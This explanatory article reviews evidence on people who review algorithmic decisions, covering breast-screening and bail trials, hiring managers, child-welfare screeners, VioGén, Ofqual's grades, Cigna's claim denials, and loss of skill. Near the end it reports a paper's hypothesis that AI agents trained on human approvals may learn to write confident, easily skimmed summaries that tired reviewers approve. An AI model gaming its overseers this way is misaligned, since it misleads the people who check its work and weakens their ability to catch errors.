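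The researchers call these results an illustration of their method, not the trial's final findings, but the results fit the wider literature. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### Why screening gained and bail did not

Radiologists get more useful feedback on their decisions than judges do. When they recall a woman for further tests, they can find out whether the software's warning was right. A judge who demands bail never learns whether the person could safely have gone home without it. The judge may hear about a released person who commits a crime, and become more cautious as a result. Radiologists also lack feedback about the women they don't recall, but they get enough to learn what a high score usually means.

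The reference standards differ too. A biopsy can usually establish whether cancer was in the breast on the day of the scan. In a bail case, the outcome is still in the future and may depend on whether the person finds work or falls out with a neighbour. No reviewer or algorithm could predict all of that, so there is less accuracy to gain.

The design of the human role may matter just as much. In MASAI, the software assigned risky scans a second reader and marked places on the image, and a radiologist can check whether a marked spot resembles a tumour. The judge received scores and a recommendation, which offer little to check in this way. They also drew on a criminal record that the judge probably already had. In laboratory experiments, pairing a person with a machine usually improved results when the person was the better of the two, but the judge was at least as good as this algorithm and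 gained nothing from it.

Finally, the mammography software was probably a better tool for its task. PRAIM's software tagged 154,891 scans as normal for radiologists who used it, and only 20 known cancers were found among them. The bail algorithm performed worse than the judge on at least one measure. These explanations overlap, and because the two trials differ in all of them, comparing the trials can't show which matters most. Even with good software, a hospital could presumably lose much of the benefit through poor use.

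### Was it the review or the software?

In MASAI, the software reduced the number of readers, showed them a risk score and marked suspicious areas. The trial had no group where the software decided alone or where readers saw the scores without the marks. It therefore shows that the whole arrangement worked, but not how much of the gain came from human review.

The software probably contributed a lot to finding the extra cancers, since radiologists found them while doing 44% fewer readings. The radiologists' contribution is easier to see in the false alarms. The software gave its highest score to 3,800 women, more than three times as many as the radiologists recalled. It flagged 655 of these women as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9%. Recalling the other 400 would have raised the recall rate from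 2.1% to about 2.8%.

Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. It shows that hospitals shouldn't recall every woman this software flags. But a hospital that let software decide alone would choose a stricter threshold, and the trial didn't test one. Some of the dismissed women may also have had cancer, as in the British study of arbiters. To measure the value of the review, researchers would have to randomly assign some flagged women to immediate recall and others to a radiologist's judgement, then follow both groups for years.

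The bail trial has a similar gap, although it compares the judge with the algorithm. The researchers found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly, either when the algorithm recommended bail or when it didn't. They did not vary how the judge received the recommendation. A judge who had to record a decision first, or who saw the recommendation only in extreme cases, might have used it differently. The researchers estimate that showing the recommendation only for people with high scores on all three risks would lower the error rate for new crimes by about one percentage point.

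These trials also don't test editing, which is a large part of what reviewers do. Radiologists and judges chose between two options, whereas a translator or a doctor correcting a machine-written note can change any word and introduce a new error. MASAI enrolled women for only 20 months, so it can't show whether radiologists who rely on the software's marks for a decade will still find the cancers it misses.

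In November 2026 England launched a £10 million trial of AI in breast screening. The trial is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A trial of that size could measure interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI did, but it will separate the value of the review from that of the software only if some scans go without the usual review.

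## What records of deployed systems show about reviewers

Most organisations never run a randomised trial, but many record what their software recommended and what the reviewer decided. These records can cover years of ordinary work, and they make overrides easy to count. It is harder to tell whether the overrides were right, because an organisation often learns how a case turned out only if the reviewer decided it one way.

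This is the selective labels problem that arose in the bail trial. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it at a small-loans company, which had no repayment data for applicants its officers had refused.

The missing outcomes can make the difference between the officers' error rate and the software's very uncertain. If officers refuse 10% of all applicants against the software's advice, they could be right about all of these people or none of them, depending on how many would have defaulted. The difference between the two error rates could then lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide.

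Researchers can get an exact answer by assuming that applicants with the same recorded details would have repaid equally often, whether or not an officer approved them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses this kind of assumption for some of its results. The assumption fails if officers noticed something that wasn't in the file, which is one of the main reasons to have a reviewer. Other researchers have looked for convenient features of the records, such as a duty rota that assigns cases almost at random.

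### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used such a rota to study 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. Their data covered 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Software scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of rearrest, and recommended detaining those with the highest score for rearrest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

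A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm selected the 80% with the lowest scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released.

Lenient judges made it possible to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had decided whom to release. Because the rota gave all the judges similar defendants, differences in misconduct came from whom they released. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who released 80% saw misconduct from 14% of those released, judges who released 90% saw 16%, and judges who released 95% saw 17%. Extending the line to 100% gives 18%, which estimates the misconduct rate if the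 algorithm had released them all. A judge who released the same number of people overall and saw misconduct from 20% of them did two percentage points worse than the algorithm.

Using the rota, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the remaining 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, and nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Without the rota, the estimate of how many judges did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what was assumed about the detained defendants.

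The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. They also had similar politics and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seemed to be how they used facts the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from pretrial staff, for instance that a defendant threatened a victim. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

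In a survey, the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more on mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail.

These results assume that judges were trying to prevent misconduct, the only aim the law allowed them. A judge with another aim could look unskilled. The researchers found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes this less of a worry. A more practical difficulty is that the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so the court could not simply let the best tenth override and bind everyone else. (The Dane County judge, who did at least as well as an algorithm, may have been unusually good, though that trial used a different tool and measured errors differently.)

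Public scrutiny doesn't seem to improve how judges use algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A court could easily mistake such a pre-election fall in overrides for better use of the tool.

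### Hiring managers who overrode a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could see the ratings but didn't have to follow them.

For each hire, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant the manager passed over, then divided the total by the largest number possible. For example, a manager has five green applicants and five yellow ones, with green the better rating, and hires three greens and one yellow. Hiring the yellow over the two remaining greens makes two exceptions. Hiring four yellows over all five greens would have made 20, so the exception rate is 10%. The average across the firms was 22%.

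Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. The researchers therefore judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Managers with exception rates one standard deviation above average hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location with a rate one standard deviation higher.

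Rejected applicants normally leave no record of how they would have done. But some applicants whom managers passed over were hired at the same place in a later month, so the researchers could compare them with the people hired first. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

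Hoffman and colleagues had figures for output per hour at some of the firms and found no sign that managers were choosing people who would work faster, even if they left sooner. A bigger weakness is that the records didn't include job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow, the data would wrongly show exceptions. The pattern held when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The managers were not randomly assigned either, so the link between exceptions and short stays is better established than its explanation, which the researchers think is bias or mistaken judgement.

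### Child-welfare screeners and a software fault

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with public services. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

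The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong information, often zeros in place of the correct values. This made some scores wrong, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors as an experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and checked whether screeners had followed the wrong ones.

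The table shows cases in which screeners saw a score between 11 and 15.

| Score on the screen | Cases investigated | Investigated families who then received services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | About 15% |

Screeners picked out many of the cases that the tool had underrated. If they had relied only on the score, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Social workers who visited the families in the underrated cases found a need for help more often. Screeners investigated cases that should have had the highest scores at about the same rate, however low the displayed score was.

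Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly called for an investigation, they still ordered one 57% of the time, compared with 66% across all cases in which it called for one. At lower scores, overestimates made no clear difference to how often screeners ordered an investigation. Sending a social worker to a family that doesn't need one is less dangerous than missing an abused child, so the screeners may have been right to be cautious.

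The study's "correct" score is the one the tool would have produced without the fault, so it could still be wrong about a child. The figures on services provide a separate check, but only for families who were investigated. Even so, the study is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors in real use.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The screeners had heard the call and could look up the same records that the tool was misreading. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool gave only a score, with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records. The study could not test any of these reasons separately.

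Extra information was not enough by itself, since hiring managers had interviews and résumés as well as the test. It seems to help most when it bears directly on the question and the reviewer can check it. A screener who sees three earlier reports of neglect in the file has a good reason to distrust a low score, whereas a manager who likes an applicant in an interview has a much weaker reason to distrust a red rating. The screeners' task was also easier in one respect, because the tool's facts were wrong. If the tool had weighed correct facts badly, looking at the file might not have revealed the error.

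It is unclear whether staff who joined after the tool arrived would do as well. They would have the same records but less practice at making the decision alone.

### Systems that people rarely overrule

Reviewers override some systems so rarely that there is little to analyse. For example, officers followed VioGén, a Spanish domestic-violence tool, in 95% of cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, takes this figure from a 2014 source, so it may not describe what officers do now.

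Eticas concluded that the officers were deferring to the system instead of using their own judgement. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* offers some support for this, reporting that some officers rely on the system blindly. But it also reports that the system performs reasonably well, so officers would have less to change. Different officers could be following it for different reasons.

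Even the outcomes are hard to interpret. A woman with a high score gets more police protection, which may prevent the predicted attack and make a correct score look like a false alarm. Durham's HART tool raises similar questions, and there is less data on it. The EDPS cites observers who said that HART's scores guided whether officers charged suspects or sent them to a rehabilitation programme, but this doesn't measure how often officers disagreed with the tool.

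Independent evidence about a tool can help explain a low override rate. Polish employment advisers rarely changed the category that an algorithm gave a job seeker. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had adjusted the formula to fit their assumptions instead of their results. The tool's quality therefore can't explain the advisers' agreement, and the pressures on them described earlier are a more likely cause.

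In 2018 HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reported that 33% of Poland's unemployed were in the third category, which shut them out of most job programmes. The rules made it difficult to change category, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska note in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that job seekers had no right of appeal. An error that an adviser missed was therefore likely to stand. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the government eventually withdrew the system after a court ruled against it on procedural grounds.

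A sudden change in a tool's recommendations can also test whether reviewers judge cases for themselves. *Risk Assessment as Policy* studies a tool that advised US immigration officers on whom to detain. On 5 June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release for anyone. The people being arrested presumably didn't become more dangerous overnight, so officers who judged each case for themselves should have started overriding the tool much more often. But overrides rose only slightly, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release.

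The officers may have taken the change as a new policy they were supposed to follow. If so, they weren't necessarily fooled by the tool, but they still weren't much of a check on it.

Recommendations can also change how much blame a person risks when making a decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One plausible reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation can point to it if the defendant later commits a crime. People may therefore agree with a system to protect themselves, even when they doubt it.

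### Three reviews that failed

In 2022 Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police in Madrid, who entered her answers to their questions into VioGén, an algorithm that scores a woman's risk. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) explains that the score determines how much protection she gets. A high score can bring police patrols, while a low one mainly brings follow-up calls. Hemid was scored as low risk. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the police accepted the score and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody and killed her seven weeks later.

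The officers could have raised the score. One death can't show that officers would have judged the risk better without the tool, and the same report says that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. But the death does show how much can depend on whether officers accept a single score. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when they have more work. If so, their review would be least reliable in busy police stations.

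Pupils in England could not sit exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted teachers' predicted grades to fit each school's past results. About 40% of pupils got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged pupils were affected disproportionately, according to the EDPS. Some of the predictions were probably too generous, so the 40% figure is not an error rate. But a strong pupil at a school with weak past results could get a lower grade because of how earlier pupils had done.

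Teachers knew the pupils but, like Ofqual's external advisers, had no power to change the results. Outside statisticians had the skills to find faults, but when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged with it only to a limited extent. Protests, rather than the review, led the government to abandon the calculated grades four days after the A-level results came out and let pupils have the grades their teachers had given them.

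In the United States, the insurer Cigna used software to flag claims in which a test or treatment didn't match the diagnoses it accepted for payment. Company doctors then signed the denials. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), reporting for ProPublica, found that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that the system sped up payments and didn't block care, because it reviewed claims after treatment.

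The doctors were qualified and had the authority to approve a claim, so the review looked strong on paper. Appeals did little to make up for the doctors' lack of time. According to an estimate in an internal document, only 5% of patients would appeal. If an insurer wrongly denied 1,000 claims and 5% of those patients appealed, even a perfect appeals process would correct only 50 denials. A low number of successful appeals is therefore poor evidence that the original decisions were right.

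### Do reviewers get worse over time?

The Allegheny screeners had learned their job without software. If people lose such skills, a review that works in its first year may no longer work by its fifth. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such a loss at four Polish colonoscopy centres. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

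The fall is large, but it might not reflect a loss of skill. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in unrecorded ways. Critics also noted that the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so tired doctors may have missed more. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark one, a habit that could be easier to reverse. In either case, a doctor who searches less actively is less likely to find what the software misses.

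*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that software agents make the problem worse. An agent may ask for permission many times during one task, and each request comes with plans, tool calls and intermediate results that take time to understand. People start approving requests without paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Over time, they also get less practice at the work itself and lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

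The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, though the operator is still expected to take over in rare and difficult cases. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop: if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may come to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. They present this as a risk they have not observed.

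Approval fatigue and loss of skill need separate evidence, because a weekend's rest can relieve fatigue but won't restore a lost skill. Much of the paper's evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own work and from studies of AI use in general, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures whether the same reviewers catch fewer errors after a year of overseeing agents.

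One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the task is still running. This difference is real but doesn't rule out learning, and feedback may have helped people in the earlier coding experiment. At work, someone who approves a hidden defect may never hear about it, so they have less chance to learn.

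Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and clearer records of an agent's actions might also help, but point out that a person still needs attention and knowledge to use them. They recommend asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and grouping related changes for review together. These measures should reduce fatigue but would do little for skill, so Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. This uses up some of the time that the software saves.

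The paper also proposes monitoring reviewers. If someone approves as much as before but spends less time on each case, their attention may be slipping. But a translator who has learned where a program usually goes wrong would leave the same record, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the page open for longer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may game them. Planting comparable errors in a reviewer's first month and again a year later would be a better test of whether attention has slipped, especially if the reviewer also did some cases without the software in both periods.
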